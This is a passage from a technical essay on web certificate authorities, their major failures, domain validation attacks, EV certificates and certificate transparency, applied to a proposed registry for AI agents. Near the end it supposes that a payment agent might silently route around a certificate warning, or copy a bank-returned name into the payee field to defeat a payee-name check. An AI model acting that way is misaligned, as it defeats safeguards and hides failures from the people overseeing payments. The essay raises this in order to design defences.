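Revocation is the weakest of these steps. If the CA's server doesn't reply when a browser checks whether a certificate has been revoked, the browser has usually accepted the certificate anyway, because otherwise an outage at the CA would take its customers' websites down too. An attacker who controls the victim's network can therefore block the check and get a revoked certificate accepted.

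None of the steps checks which CA Brightwell uses. A signature from a root or intermediate is valid for any domain, unless that root or intermediate carries a limit on domains.

### What a browser assumes about CAs

A successful validation supports the conclusion that the browser has reached Brightwell's domain only if four things are true:

- The CA correctly checked that the applicant controlled the domain.
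- Nobody else can use the CA's signing key.
- The CA is honest, both about what it signs and about its mistakes.
- No other trusted CA will sign a certificate for the same domain and give it to someone else.

All four have failed. Symantec and one of its partners issued certificates without the required checks, and an intruder used DigiNotar's signing keys. WoSign, a Chinese CA, is probably the clearest case of dishonesty. In 2016 Mozilla concluded that WoSign had backdated certificates to get around a ban on an obsolete algorithm and had concealed its purchase of another CA, StartCom. Browsers stopped trusting both CAs.

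A website can do the least about the last assumption. Even if Brightwell chooses a careful CA, an attacker will use a different one. Google had not asked DigiNotar for a certificate, yet most browsers accepted the one that DigiNotar's servers signed for Google's domains.

### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration of Dutch notaries. By 2011 it sold website certificates and ran CAs for the Dutch government, whose services relied on them for tasks such as vehicle registration. The security firm Fox-IT investigated a break-in at DigiNotar, and *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) is the final report of that investigation.

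The company had been careful about physical security. Staff needed a hand scan and a PIN to enter the room that held its CA servers, and two people had to approve each ordinary request. The signing keys were in a separate hardware device, which employees unlocked with smartcards.

On June 17 an intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers, one of them through a known software flaw. The network had 24 segments, but the firewall between them allowed many exceptions. By July 1 the intruder had passed through the office network to the segment with the CA servers, and could operate them by remote desktop through a tunnel. The smartcards that unlocked the signing keys gave little protection, because at least some keys were already unlocked for the CA software to sign its regular lists of revoked certificates. The intruder could therefore use the keys without stealing them, and produced the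 first rogue certificate on July 10.

Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 rogue certificates and warned that there could be more. The names on them included Google, Skype, Facebook, the CIA, Mossad and several other certificate authorities.

DigiNotar had an automatic daily test that compared new certificates with its records, but the test was not working. When staff restored it on July 19, it exposed the break-in at once. They revoked the rogue certificates they could find, brought in a security firm and by the end of July believed the matter was under control, while the public still knew nothing about it.

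They had missed a certificate for all of Google's subdomains. Its only trace on the CA server was a serial number in a deleted file. From August 4, someone used it on a huge scale against people in Iran, sending them to fake Google sites. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attacker most likely did this by poisoning DNS caches. The fake sites passed ordinary validation because they used DigiNotar's certificate, so the attacker could collect passwords and read email.

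Many of the victims' browsers did check whether the certificate had been revoked. DigiNotar's server replied 654,313 times, to 298,140 network addresses, that the certificate was good. The server reported a certificate as good unless DigiNotar had revoked it, and DigiNotar did not know this one existed. About 95% of the addresses were in Iran. The address count is only a rough guide to the number of victims, since people share addresses and some old browsers never sent the query.

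On August 28 a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google help forum that Chrome was showing a certificate warning. Chrome kept a record of which certificates to accept for Google's own domains, a practice called pinning, and it rejected this one. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next evening, 50 days after the intruder made it and 41 days after staff first noticed the break-in.

The intruder had also tampered with the logs, which were on the same servers as the CA software, so the logs could reveal some rogue certificates but could not rule out others. Some rogue certificates might have carried the serial numbers of genuine ones. This left no safe way to keep part of DigiNotar's business. On September 3 the Dutch government withdrew its trust and moved to take control of the company's operations, and most browser makers that still trusted DigiNotar dropped it. A court declared the company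 bankrupt on September 20. The government's certificates stayed in use for another week after that, and the tax administration kept some for longer with extra safeguards.

### Comodo, 2011

One of the scripts on DigiNotar's servers contained a signature that investigators had seen after a break-in at Comodo, a larger CA, that March. Comodo let partner firms called registration authorities check applicants on its behalf. According to Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011), an attacker got into one partner's account, added a new user and ordered nine certificates. The certificates covered login pages at Yahoo, Skype and Microsoft, two Google sites, and Mozilla's browser add-on site. Comodo's own servers and keys were safe, but its system signed the orders because they came from a partner.

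Comodo found the nine certificates within hours and revoked them. It knew that the attacker had received one of them, and it saw no sign of an attack on users. It concluded that a state was probably responsible because the connections came mainly from Iran and the targets were communication services rather than banks, but that evidence is suggestive at best.

The browser makers then had to decide how to handle an attacker who might block revocation checks. Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) explains that telling users to insist on a revocation answer, or to stop trusting Comodo, risked breaking a significant part of the web. Mozilla instead wrote the serial numbers of the bad certificates into Firefox and released the update on March 22, six days after Comodo reported the problem. It kept quiet until then, which it later called the wrong decision. Comodo had also limited Mozilla's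 options by signing the certificates directly with a root key. Mozilla asked Comodo to use a separate intermediate key for each partner so that a browser could block one partner without blocking the rest.

### Symantec, 2015 to 2018

Symantec had bought several of the oldest CAs, and in January 2015 it accounted for more than 30% of valid certificates. That year it admitted that its staff had made 23 test certificates, without the owners' knowledge, for domains belonging to Google, Opera and three other organisations. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015) reports that Google found several more in a few minutes using the public certificate logs. Symantec looked again and found another 164, covering 76 domains. Its staff had been making such certificates since April 2009, according to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*.

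On January 19, 2017, the independent researcher Andrew Ayer reported about 270 suspicious certificates from several CAs, which he had found by searching the logs for words such as "test" and "example". Symantec explained in *Symantec Response T* (Medin, 2017) that its Korean partner CrossCert had issued 127 of them. Symantec's software had flagged the requests, but CrossCert's managers had overridden the flags. CrossCert had passed its latest audit, but all 127 certificates dated from outside the audited year. The audit had also left out some of the CAs CrossCert could use, to save money, and the auditor's report did not mention this.

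By March, Google put the number of wrongly issued certificates at 30,000 or more. Symantec stood by the figure of 127 and said that no consumer had been harmed. The figures probably differ because Symantec counted certificates it knew to be wrong, while Google seems to have included those that partners had approved without proper oversight. The larger count is more useful to a relying party, which cannot tell which of the partners' checks were sound.

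Symantec agreed to hand the work to an outside operator and then sold the business to DigiCert, another CA. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) scheduled the removal in stages. Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's oldest certificates in April 2018. That October, 21 months after Ayer's report, it stopped accepting the rest, except for a few from independently run CAs.

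### Entrust in 2024 and the removals since

Entrust lost its place over a much less alarming mistake, which did not put any certificate in the wrong hands. Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024) records that in March 2024, after an alert from Ryan Dickson of Google's Chrome team, Entrust found that about 26,668 of its certificates lacked a required link to its policies. These were extended validation certificates, for which a CA also checks the organisation behind the domain.

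Under the rules, Entrust had five days to revoke the certificates. Entrust argued that this would burden its customers and the web for no good reason, since the problem came from a mismatch between two rulebooks. It also acknowledged still issuing certificates with the same fault. By May 1 it had revoked only 55% of the affected certificates, according to Mozilla (2024). Wilson (2024), writing for Mozilla's root program, listed earlier incidents that Entrust had also been slow to fix and asked for a credible plan by June 7.

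On June 27, Google announced in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates, and it eventually set the cutoff at November 12. Google cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Mozilla set its own cutoff at the end of November. Cloudflare told its users that Entrust had arranged to supply its customers with certificates from another CA, SSL.com.

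Entrust was surely right that the missing link endangered nobody. But a root program can rarely see how a CA handles a serious attack until one happens, and a CA that won't follow the revocation rules over a small fault may not follow them over a large one. In March 2026, Mozilla (2026) proposed separating revocations that matter for security, such as those for stolen keys, from administrative ones.

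In May 2025 Chrome announced that it would reject certificates issued after July 31 by two more CAs, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites repeated compliance failures and a "loss of integrity" over the previous year but names no certificates, so outsiders can't judge from the announcement how serious the failures were.

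The removals of 2026 look more like maintenance. On July 1 Chrome was due to drop three DigiCert roots under a rule that roots used for website certificates must not also serve other uses, such as signing software. DigiCert assured customers in *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026) that existing website certificates would work until they expired. On July 10 Chrome's root program told Firmaprofesional, a Spanish CA, that some of its intermediate certificates broke the same rule, according to the CA's incident report (clopez, 2026, in *Firmaprofesional*). Mozilla is retiring roots by age. Under the schedule in its *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*, roots with keys from 2006 and 2007 stopped being trusted for websites in April 2026.

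### The weakest link

Suppose a browser trusts 100 CAs, and each has a 1% chance in any given year of issuing a certificate to the wrong party. The chance that one particular CA gets through the year safely is 0.99. The chance that all of them do is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37. So the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The 1% is only an illustration, and real CAs differ a great deal. The calculation also assumes that one CA's failure doesn't change the chance of another's. The signature at both Comodo and DigiNotar is a reason to doubt this, because one attacker may have broken into both within four months. A flaw in software that many CAs share would link their failures even more closely. If failures cluster, the average is still one per year, but the chance of at least one in a year is lower than 63% and the bad years are worse. In the extreme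 case where all 100 CAs always fail together, that chance is 1%.

An attacker who can choose which CA to break into needs only one that is poorly secured, so the security of the average CA hardly matters. Breaking into DigiNotar, a fairly small CA, was enough to impersonate Google. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that the security of every CA is essential to the whole system.

By the same formula, cutting the list to 20 CAs would lower the figure to 18%, and making each CA ten times safer would lower it to about 10%. If only one CA could vouch for Brightwell's domain, Brightwell's risk would be 1%, however badly the other 99 behaved.

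Domain owners can publish a DNS record that names the CAs they use, and other CAs are supposed to refuse requests for those domains. But each CA has to check the record itself, and an intruder who controls its servers can skip that check. The restriction is much stronger if the relying party enforces it, as Chrome did for Google's domains in 2011.

### How root programs discipline CAs

A CA's paying customers are website owners, who want certificates quickly and hate replacing them at short notice. A CA that seldom revokes certificates is convenient for them. The people a false certificate would harm pay the CA nothing and usually don't know its name.

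Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla hold CAs to account through root programs, which decide which CAs their software trusts. A CA has little to sell if one of these companies stops trusting it. To be listed, CAs must pass regular audits and follow rules from the CA/Browser Forum, a body of CAs and browser makers. Several programs also expect a public report on each mistake. A program can block single certificates, refuse those issued after a certain date, or remove the CA. The Chrome Root Program's *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) restates Chrome's policy that a CA must provide users with more value than risk.

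Removing a CA first hurts its customers, most of whom did nothing wrong. In the public discussion of Google's Symantec proposal, a website owner who had used StartCom complained that dropping that CA had harmed huge numbers of bystanders. Another participant replied that once a CA has proved untrustworthy, none of its certificates can be relied on. Both had a point, and the conflict between protecting bystanders and removing an untrustworthy CA gets worse as the CA gets bigger.

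Symantec's certificates accounted for 42% of Firefox's certificate checks. Google thought this figure exaggerated the likely disruption because it gave busy sites a lot of weight, but still judged it too risky to remove Symantec immediately. Users who see warnings on many legitimate sites learn to click past them, and if only one browser drops a CA, they tend to blame the browser. Google first proposed August 2017 as the date to act, and Mozilla proposed late 2017. The final plan, which Google called a response to feedback, set the first large cutoff for April 2018. By contrast, most browsers had stopped trusting DigiNotar within about a week of the Gmail user's post.

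Symantec's removal showed that browsers can stop trusting a CA, which one reader of Mozilla's blog had thought impossible after the Comodo break-in. It also supports the view that the system has improved under pressure. Outsiders found Symantec's bad certificates by searching public logs, whereas the discovery in 2011 depended on one user and one browser. Chrome can now reject a CA's new certificates while accepting its old ones until they expire. It dates each certificate by when it was logged, so a CA can't avoid rejection by backdating. Shorter certificate lifetimes also help, because a CA's customers will soon need new certificates anyway. The maximum lifetime fell to 200 days in March 2026.

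We find this reply mostly convincing, with two reservations. First, the mistakes keep recurring. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025), a practitioner's comment, responded to the news about Chunghwa and Netlock with weariness rather than surprise. Second, the discipline affects only software that follows the root program's decisions. Apple's rules prevent Chrome on iPhones from using Chrome's own list. An agent that fetches pages through a programming library may use another list, and a plain file of root certificates can't include a rule like "nothing issued after November 12". Such an agent could keep accepting new certificates from a CA that browsers reject.

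### What a registry of agents would take on

A registry that vouches for agents, as Courtney and colleagues propose, would be the same kind of third party as a certificate authority. If relying parties accept many registries and let each one vouch for any agent, the same weakest-link arithmetic applies. A payment agent would be exposed to the worst-run registry on its list, even if Brightwell had registered its invoicing agent with the best-run one.

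The obvious remedy is to limit each registry to a defined set of names and have the relying party's software enforce the limit. A registry for Dutch companies then could not vouch for a Korean bank, even if attackers broke into the registry. Web certificates can carry such limits, but browsers started without them and could not easily impose them later on CAs that already sold certificates worldwide. A new system has a better chance of enforcing these limits if it includes them from the start.

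Removing a registry should also not stop the business that depends on it. This requires short-lived credentials, a second registry that can take over, and a separate signing key for each partner that checks applicants. These arrangements are easy to set up while a registry is small. Once it vouches for two fifths of all agents, whoever wants to remove it will face the same choice Google faced with Symantec, and possibly a harder one if the agents make payments around the clock.

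Somebody independent must have the power to remove an authority. On the web, browser makers had this power because they controlled the software that relied on the certificates, and most did not depend on selling certificates. An AI company that runs the registry and also supplies the agents relying on it would be judging its own mistakes. The CrossCert case suggests that audits are a poor substitute for an independent party with the power of removal.

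Finally, a registry needs reports of failed checks. The Google certificate was discovered because a person saw a warning, thought it odd and posted it on a forum. An agent that gets the same warning might abandon the task, or look for another way to complete it, without telling anyone. Agents' software should therefore refuse the connection and send the rejected certificate to someone who can investigate.

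## Control of a domain and identity of an organisation

Most of the CAs described so far got into trouble by skipping checks or losing control of their own systems. But even a careful CA can vouch only for what it has checked. It may have checked that an applicant controlled a domain at the time of the check, or that the applicant is a particular legal entity, such as a company in a national register.

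An agent paying Brightwell needs to know which legal entity it is paying, but most certificates cover only the domain. For about twelve years, browsers displayed the legal names of some companies, and people took almost no notice. Software could make better use of legal identity than people did if it compares registration numbers instead of names and starts with the right number.

### How a CA checks control of a domain

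CAs used to do much of this by email, and a person clicked a link to confirm the request. Software now handles most requests through a standard called ACME, which Barnes, Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME)*, set out. Its best-known user is Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit CA whose free certificates helped HTTPS to spread. If Brightwell wants a certificate for brightwell.test, a program on its web server does roughly the following:

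1. It generates a key pair for an account with the CA, and signs all its later requests with the account's private key.
2. It orders a certificate for brightwell.test.
3. The CA sends back a long random string, called a token.
4. The program joins the token to a fingerprint of the account's public key. It publishes the result in a file at a fixed place on the website, or publishes a hash of it in a DNS record under the domain.
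5. The CA looks up the domain, fetches the file or record and compares it with the value it expects.
6. If the two match, the program sends the CA the public key for the website, and the CA signs the certificate.

The token is random, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The fingerprint ties the answer to one account, so another applicant who sees the published file can't use it to complete their own order.

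The weak point is step 5. The CA has no key for Brightwell yet, so it has to find the server through the DNS and the internet's routing. HTTPS can't protect the check, because Brightwell is still applying for the certificate that HTTPS needs. The CA therefore tests whether the applicant can control, for a few seconds, what the CA sees at the domain. Normally only the domain's owner can do that. The agent registry that Courtney and colleagues propose also uses ACME, so any way of getting around the check would work there too.

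### Diverting the CA's traffic

The internet consists of many separate networks, whose routers announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach. Routers accept many of these announcements without proof. An attacker who controls a network can therefore announce Brightwell's addresses as its own, and some of the traffic meant for Brightwell will go to the attacker.

If the diverted traffic includes the CA's, the attacker can order a certificate for brightwell.test, answer the challenge and then withdraw the announcement. The diversion may last only minutes, but the certificate is genuine and works for months. In February 2022, thieves used this method against users of KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange's website loaded a script from another company's server. The thieves diverted that server's traffic and obtained a certificate for its domain. They then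 sent visitors a malicious script and stole about $1.9 million, without having to break into the exchange or the CA.

CAs now respond by repeating the check from several places on the internet, and industry rules have required this since 2025. They do this because a false announcement usually competes with the true one, and each router picks whichever route looks better from its location, so an attacker's route may be chosen in one region but not in another. Unmitigated Risk's *Exploring the Potential of Domain Control Notaries for MPDV in WebPKI* argues that CAs could cut the cost and improve security by working together on these checks.

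Suppose that a false announcement has a 30% chance of capturing the traffic from any one location. A CA that checks from a single place is fooled 30% of the time. Now suppose that it checks from its main location and four others, and refuses the certificate if more than one of the four disagrees. The attacker has to capture the main location and at least three of the four, and the chance of that is

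0.3 × (4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 + 0.3⁴) ≈ 2.5%

The real improvement is probably smaller, because locations that share a large network provider tend to be captured together. An attacker can sometimes divert more traffic by announcing a narrower range of addresses than Brightwell does. Routers use the narrower range wherever the announcement reaches them, so the false route can be used almost everywhere, and extra locations then add little protection.

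### The expired .mobi domain

Checking from several places doesn't help if the CA queries the wrong server every time. This happened in 2024 with WHOIS, an old system for looking up who registered a domain. Some CAs emailed the confirmation link to a contact address taken from WHOIS.

Each top-level domain, such as .com or .mobi, has its own WHOIS server, and much WHOIS software has a built-in list of these servers. Some years before 2024, the .mobi registry moved its server to a new domain, and the old domain later expired. watchTowr Labs' *We Spent $20 To Achieve RCE And Accidentally Became The Admins* (2024) describes how the security company's researchers bought the old domain for $20 and set up a WHOIS server there on August 30. By September 4, the server had received 2.5 million queries from more than 135,000 systems, including mail servers belonging to governments and armed forces.

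Several CAs were among those whose systems queried the server. The researchers copied the format of the real record for microsoft.mobi, put in their own email address and started an order with GlobalSign. GlobalSign's system offered to send the confirmation link to that address. They stopped there, so they showed that the check would have failed but did not obtain a false certificate. They also tried Entrust, which was using the correct server.

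GlobalSign heard about this from a journalist and blocked new .mobi certificates within five hours. According to its incident report (Bonjean, 2024), the company found no wrongly issued .mobi certificates. But when it compared the rest of its WHOIS list with current records, it found 264 certificates, across 14 top-level domains, whose validation it could no longer rely on. It revoked all of them by September 13. Most of them probably belonged to the right owners, but GlobalSign could not show this from its earlier checks.

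GlobalSign first corrected its list of WHOIS servers to match the one kept by IANA, the body that coordinates top-level domains. It then decided that IANA's list wasn't good enough either, because registries report their own servers and IANA can't make them keep the entries up to date. So it turned off automated WHOIS checks, and the CA/Browser Forum has since banned the method. ICANN's *Rogue WHOIS Server Exploit Notice* (2025) warned that people had created rogue WHOIS servers by registering the expired domains of old ones.

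The CA stored a correct identifier but kept using it after it had passed to someone else. An agent's address book can go wrong in the same way. Suppose Brightwell rebrands, moves to a new domain and lets the old one lapse. If a stranger buys the old domain, the address book entry will lead to the stranger, who can get a valid certificate for that domain.

### How the proof ages

A certificate has a related problem, because the check behind it happened in the past. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) describes certificates as "representations of a point in time state of reality."

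If a stationery shop buys brightwell.test, Brightwell's last certificate for the domain stays valid until it expires. Anyone who still has the matching private key could pose as the shop, but they would also have to divert its visitors, for instance by poisoning a DNS cache. The same risk arises when a website leaves a hosting company that held its private key. The CA made no mistake in either case, since the certificate was accurate when the CA signed it.

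The proof may also be older than the certificate, because a CA may reuse a domain check for later certificates. The check continues to age until the certificate expires, so under the rules in force until March 2026, a browser could accept a certificate based on a check more than two years old. The table shows the limits in days. Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* gives the same lifetimes and dates.

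| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Maximum age of the domain check at issue | Oldest check a browser could be relying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 | 398 | 796 |
| March 15, 2026 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| March 15, 2027 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| March 15, 2029 | 47 | 10 | 57 |

The schedule still stands. DigiCert gives its customers the same dates and keeps its certificates a day below each limit to be safe. If a domain changes hands at a random point in a certificate's life, the old certificate has on average half its lifetime left. That average was up to 199 days under the old limit, is up to 100 now, and will be at most 24 from 2029.

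Apple proposed the schedule, and it passed in April 2025 with no votes against. All four browser makers and 25 CAs voted for it, while five CAs abstained. The CAs' support is a little surprising, since their customers dislike replacing certificates. But after a proposal for a milder limit failed in 2019, Apple imposed that limit through its own root program, so CAs had reason to think that opposition would achieve little. Renewing by hand every few weeks is also impractical, and according to the ballot, the change should push more website owners towards automatic renewal.

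Shortening certificate lifetimes, for example from 398 days to 47, does little against an attacker who diverts a CA's traffic and steals from visitors the same day.

### Why revocation wasn't enough

A CA can in principle revoke a certificate as soon as the domain changes hands, but revocation checks can miss a false certificate, as the DigiNotar case showed. The ballot also lists practical problems with these checks. A single page may load content from dozens of domains, and the browser may have to query a CA about the certificate for each. Some of these queries time out and slow the page down, which is one reason browsers gave up on them. A query can also reveal to the CA which site a person is visiting.

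Firefox now has a better method, CRLite, which gives the browser a compressed record of revoked certificates to check on the user's machine. The check doesn't reveal which sites the user visits, and an attacker can't get a revoked certificate accepted just by blocking one query. According to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025), CRLite has been available on desktop since version 142 and on Android since version 145.

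CRLite still depends on somebody asking the CA to revoke the certificate. After a domain sale, the seller has no reason to ask, and the buyer may not know that the old certificate exists. Expiry requires no action from anyone, and virtually all software that validates certificates checks the date. Many programming libraries reject expired certificates but don't check revocation unless a developer sets that up, so an agent that uses one of these libraries gets more protection from short lifetimes than from CRLite.

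### The second Stripe, Inc

None of this tells a relying party who owns the domain. Extended validation (EV) certificates were meant to provide that information. Before issuing one, a CA confirms that the applicant is a registered company or other legal entity, and includes its legal name, place of incorporation and registration number in the certificate. Browsers used to display the name, usually with a country code, beside the web address. The process took days or weeks and cost more than domain validation.

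In December 2017, the security researcher Ian Carroll showed that a certificate authority could check a company's identity honestly and still produce a misleading result. The well-known payments company Stripe is incorporated in Delaware. Carroll formed another company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and got an EV certificate for it from Comodo. Browsers then displayed the payments company's name next to the address of Carroll's website. Carroll, quoted by Bramus (2018) in *Extended Validation Is Broken*, spent less than an hour and about $177, including $100 to form the company. The certificate arrived about 48 hours later.

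Comodo had followed the rules and everything in the certificate was true, but Comodo revoked it about four months later. Comodo CA (2018) explained that an employee had revoked it after Carroll posted an image of what looked like a copy of the payments company's site. Senior managers then decided that Carroll had made no known attempt to deceive anyone with the certificate, and they apologised and offered a new one. By then GoDaddy had also issued a certificate to Carroll's company and revoked it.

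The GoDaddy certificate set off an argument on Mozilla's security mailing list, in a thread that Hardeman (2018) started, *Sigh. stripe.ian.sh back with EV certificate for Stripe, Inc of Kentucky*. Hardeman thought that a CA should have known better, because internet users who see "Stripe" expect the payments company. Others replied that company names aren't unique and that Carroll's company had as much right to its name as any other. Ryan Sleevi asked whether a small firm should lose its certificate when a more popular firm with the same name wanted one. Sleevi also suggested that browsers might be at fault for displaying only part of the identity in the certificate.

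We think Sleevi's side had the better argument. If CAs reserve a name for its most famous holder, they have to decide which companies matter, and they have no fair way to do that. DigiCert had tried a version of this. Rowley and Hollebeek, writing for the company, report that it refused EV requests for the names Stripe and Cloudflare, although the guidelines allowed them, because both companies were already its customers. That protects those customers only from certificates DigiCert itself would issue, since an applicant can go to another CA.

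### What people did when the company name disappeared

The argument over names would matter less if nobody looked at them. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people do. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the EV company name from a random 1% of users of its standard version and kept it for another 1%, with millions of browsers in each group. If people relied on the name, those who couldn't see it should have been slower to type in passwords or card numbers, or quicker to leave.

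| On sites with EV certificates | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted per 100 page visits | 43.45 | 43.49 |
| Saved card suggestions that users accepted | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Visits that ended with closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Downloads started per 100 page visits | 3.77 | 3.44 |
| Visits in which users opened the page information box | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The company name was part of the button that opened the box, so some of the extra clicks may have been accidental. The researchers also examined the 20 most visited EV sites separately. On one of them, users who couldn't see the name loaded about 14 pages each, compared with 19 for users who could, and this difference remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. It is the only real sign in the data that the name mattered to anyone,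 though the measure didn't adjust for how much each person browsed.

The experiment hid the name on genuine websites that otherwise looked normal, so it imitated an attack that uses a near-perfect copy at a convincing address. On a less convincing fake, a missing name might still prompt some people to look at the address more closely.

Thompson and colleagues tested Carroll's attack with a survey. They showed 592 people in the US a PayPal login page and 650 people in the UK an HSBC one, and varied the country code beside the company name. Some participants saw the right code, some saw none, and others saw the code for Mexico, Russia or Brazil. The code made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in. At most 8% of any US group and 5% of any UK group mentioned it, and one participant wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit."

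People do little better with web addresses. In another survey, 1,180 people in the US saw a Google login page at accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com, an address that belongs to whoever controls tinyurl.com. The researchers tried several ways of drawing attention to the real domain, and none made a significant difference.

All six researchers worked at Google, which already favoured less prominent security indicators. But their findings agree with smaller studies from the 2000s, and it is hard to see how bias could have produced the near-identical figures in the table. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, cited the research when it announced that Chrome 77 would move the company name into the page information box, and added that the names could confuse users. For example, the certificate for the personal finance site mint.com named its parent company, "Intuit Inc." Computerworld's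 *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals* gave the planned dates as September 10, 2019 for Chrome and October 22 for Firefox. Safari had dropped the name the year before.

EU law has since brought legal identity back to one browser. The EU's rules on digital identity require browsers to recognise qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs), which identify the person or organisation behind a site, and to display that identity. In the long dispute over these rules, security researchers and browser makers warned in open letters that they could damage trust on the web, while some supporters called these arguments disinformation (Dikshit, *EU Policies Meet Global Practices*, 2025). Firefox supports QWACs from version 153 (Mozilla, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2*, 2026), released on July 21, 2026 (MDN, *Firefox 153 release notes for developers (Stable)*,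 2026). The 2019 results give little reason to expect that displaying the name will protect people this time.

### Could software tell the two companies apart?

Extended Validation (EV) certificates failed partly because people don't notice a missing name or a wrong country code. A program can compare every field each time, so legal identity could still help an agent even though it didn't help people much. The two companies named Stripe are a good test case because Kentucky's business register lists both.

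The entry that fits Carroll's account is the Kentucky Secretary of State's *Stripe, Inc*. That company was formed on December 6, 2017 and is now inactive. The payments company also registered in Kentucky, and its details come from an *Annual Report* (2021) filed with the Kentucky Secretary of State.

| What the agent compares | Kentucky company | Payments company | Different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, ignoring capitals and punctuation | Stripe, Inc | STRIPE, INC. | No |
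| Country | US | US | No |
| State whose register lists it | Kentucky | Kentucky | No |
| State of incorporation | Kentucky | Delaware | Yes |
| Number in Kentucky's register | 1004132 | 1034783 | Yes |

Browsers displayed the name and country, which don't distinguish the companies. The state of incorporation does, but it is less reliable than the number. A state generally won't register two active corporations under one name, but it may let someone reuse the name after the first company closes, so the same name and state could refer to different companies in different years.

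The number identifies a company only within one register. The payments company has a different number in Delaware, where it is incorporated, and its EV certificate would contain that one. An agent that had stored the Kentucky number would therefore reject the genuine company.

A Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a code of 20 letters and digits, issued under an international standard, that refers to one legal entity worldwide and links to a public record of its name, address and registration. The last two digits are a checksum, which catches most typing errors and most codes that a model makes up, since a random code passes about once in 97 tries. The agent should still look the code up, because a code that passes may belong to nobody or to the wrong company.

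If the payment agent's supplier record contains the payments company's LEI, and the agent requires the other party to prove that it is the entity with that LEI, Carroll's company fails the check. It could get its own LEI, but the code would be different. Comparing the codes exactly would therefore have stopped the attack that worked on people.

Both conditions are hard to meet, however. Somebody has to put the right LEI in the supplier record. If the agent instead searches a database for "Stripe, Inc", it may find two entries and have to choose between them, as with the two Sophia Silvas. An LEI copied from a forged invoice would lead to the forger's company. Proof is also difficult because LEIs are public, and anyone can paste one into a form or a web page. An LEI is evidence of identity only if a trusted party has checked that the applicant may act for the company and has signed a binding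 between the LEI and a key or domain. In Courtney and colleagues' design, an LEI is an optional field that raises an agent's identity score. An agent should find out who verified that field before relying on it.

Many small firms have no LEI, because the system grew out of financial regulation and a company usually has to pay to get and renew one. A printer like Brightwell may be one of them. For these firms, the practical substitute is a national registration number together with the name of the register. In a corporate group, the legal entity that sends an invoice may be a subsidiary with its own LEI, so requiring an exact match with the parent's LEI will reject a genuine supplier. Those false alarms seem acceptable for a $50,000 payment, as long as they go to a person who can find out which entity the contract names.

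### Matching a name to an account number

In the payment example, the agent can verify the company's identity and still not know whether the account it is paying belongs to that company, because no web certificate contains an account number. Banks can check this, since they know who holds each account. The largest UK banks began checking payee names in 2020, under a scheme called Confirmation of Payee. Banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar service, Verification of Payee, since October 2025.

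The two services work similarly. The payer enters a name and an account number, and the payer's bank sends both to the payee's bank. That bank compares the name with the one on the account and reports a match, a close match or no match. For a close match, it also returns the name on the account. The payer sees the result before deciding whether to send the money.

This check directly addresses the forged email that gives new bank details for Brightwell. If the thief's account is in another name, the bank reports no match. The check is weaker against a thief who has registered a company called Brightwell and opened an account for it, which is Carroll's attack applied to a bank account. It can't detect that the agent chose Brightwell Logistics by mistake, because that firm's name and account number do match. The EU rules also let banks offer a check against an identifier such as an LEI or a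 tax number, which would stop the thief who copied the name if the agent had the right identifier.

It is hard to say how much fraud these checks prevent. Reported UK losses from scams in which victims send the money themselves rose in 2021, the first full year after the largest banks adopted the check, and fell only slowly afterwards. Losses might have risen further without the check, and many of these scams don't depend on a false name, so the figures don't show that it failed. Thieves can also prepare a victim for the warning by inventing a reason why the account is in another name.

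An agent may be harder to persuade than a hurried clerk, but it could still defeat the check. If the bank reports a close match and returns the name "Brightwel Print Ltd", an agent trying to complete the payment might copy that name into the payee field and try again. The bank would then report a match, but the result would be worthless because the bank would be comparing its own record with itself. The payment software should take the name from the supplier record and prevent the agent from changing it. Companies should also be careful with batch payments, because EU rules let business customers opt out of the check when they submit many payments together, as a payment agent may well do.

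## Certificate transparency

An intruder who controls a CA, as happened at DigiNotar in 2011, can use it to sign a false certificate that only the attacker and the victims see. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes that break-in as the event that prompted certificate transparency (CT).

CT makes a false certificate hard to keep secret, though it does not stop a CA from signing one. CAs enter their certificates in public logs, and browsers reject a certificate that comes without evidence that it was logged. Domain owners can then check the logs for certificates they didn't order. Brightwell has to make this check for its own domain because a browser can't tell whether Brightwell ordered a certificate, and the CA may have been fooled.

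### How a log proves what it contains

A public log is of little use if its operator can secretly delete an embarrassing entry, so CT logs store their entries in a Merkle tree, a structure built from hashes. These hashes, or fingerprints, are 32 bytes long, and nobody has a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

Suppose a log holds eight certificates, and Brightwell's is the third. The log's software hashes each certificate to get H1 to H8. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so H12 is the hash of H1 and H2 together. It repeats this with the results until one hash is left.

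```
                    root
             /                \
         H1234                H5678
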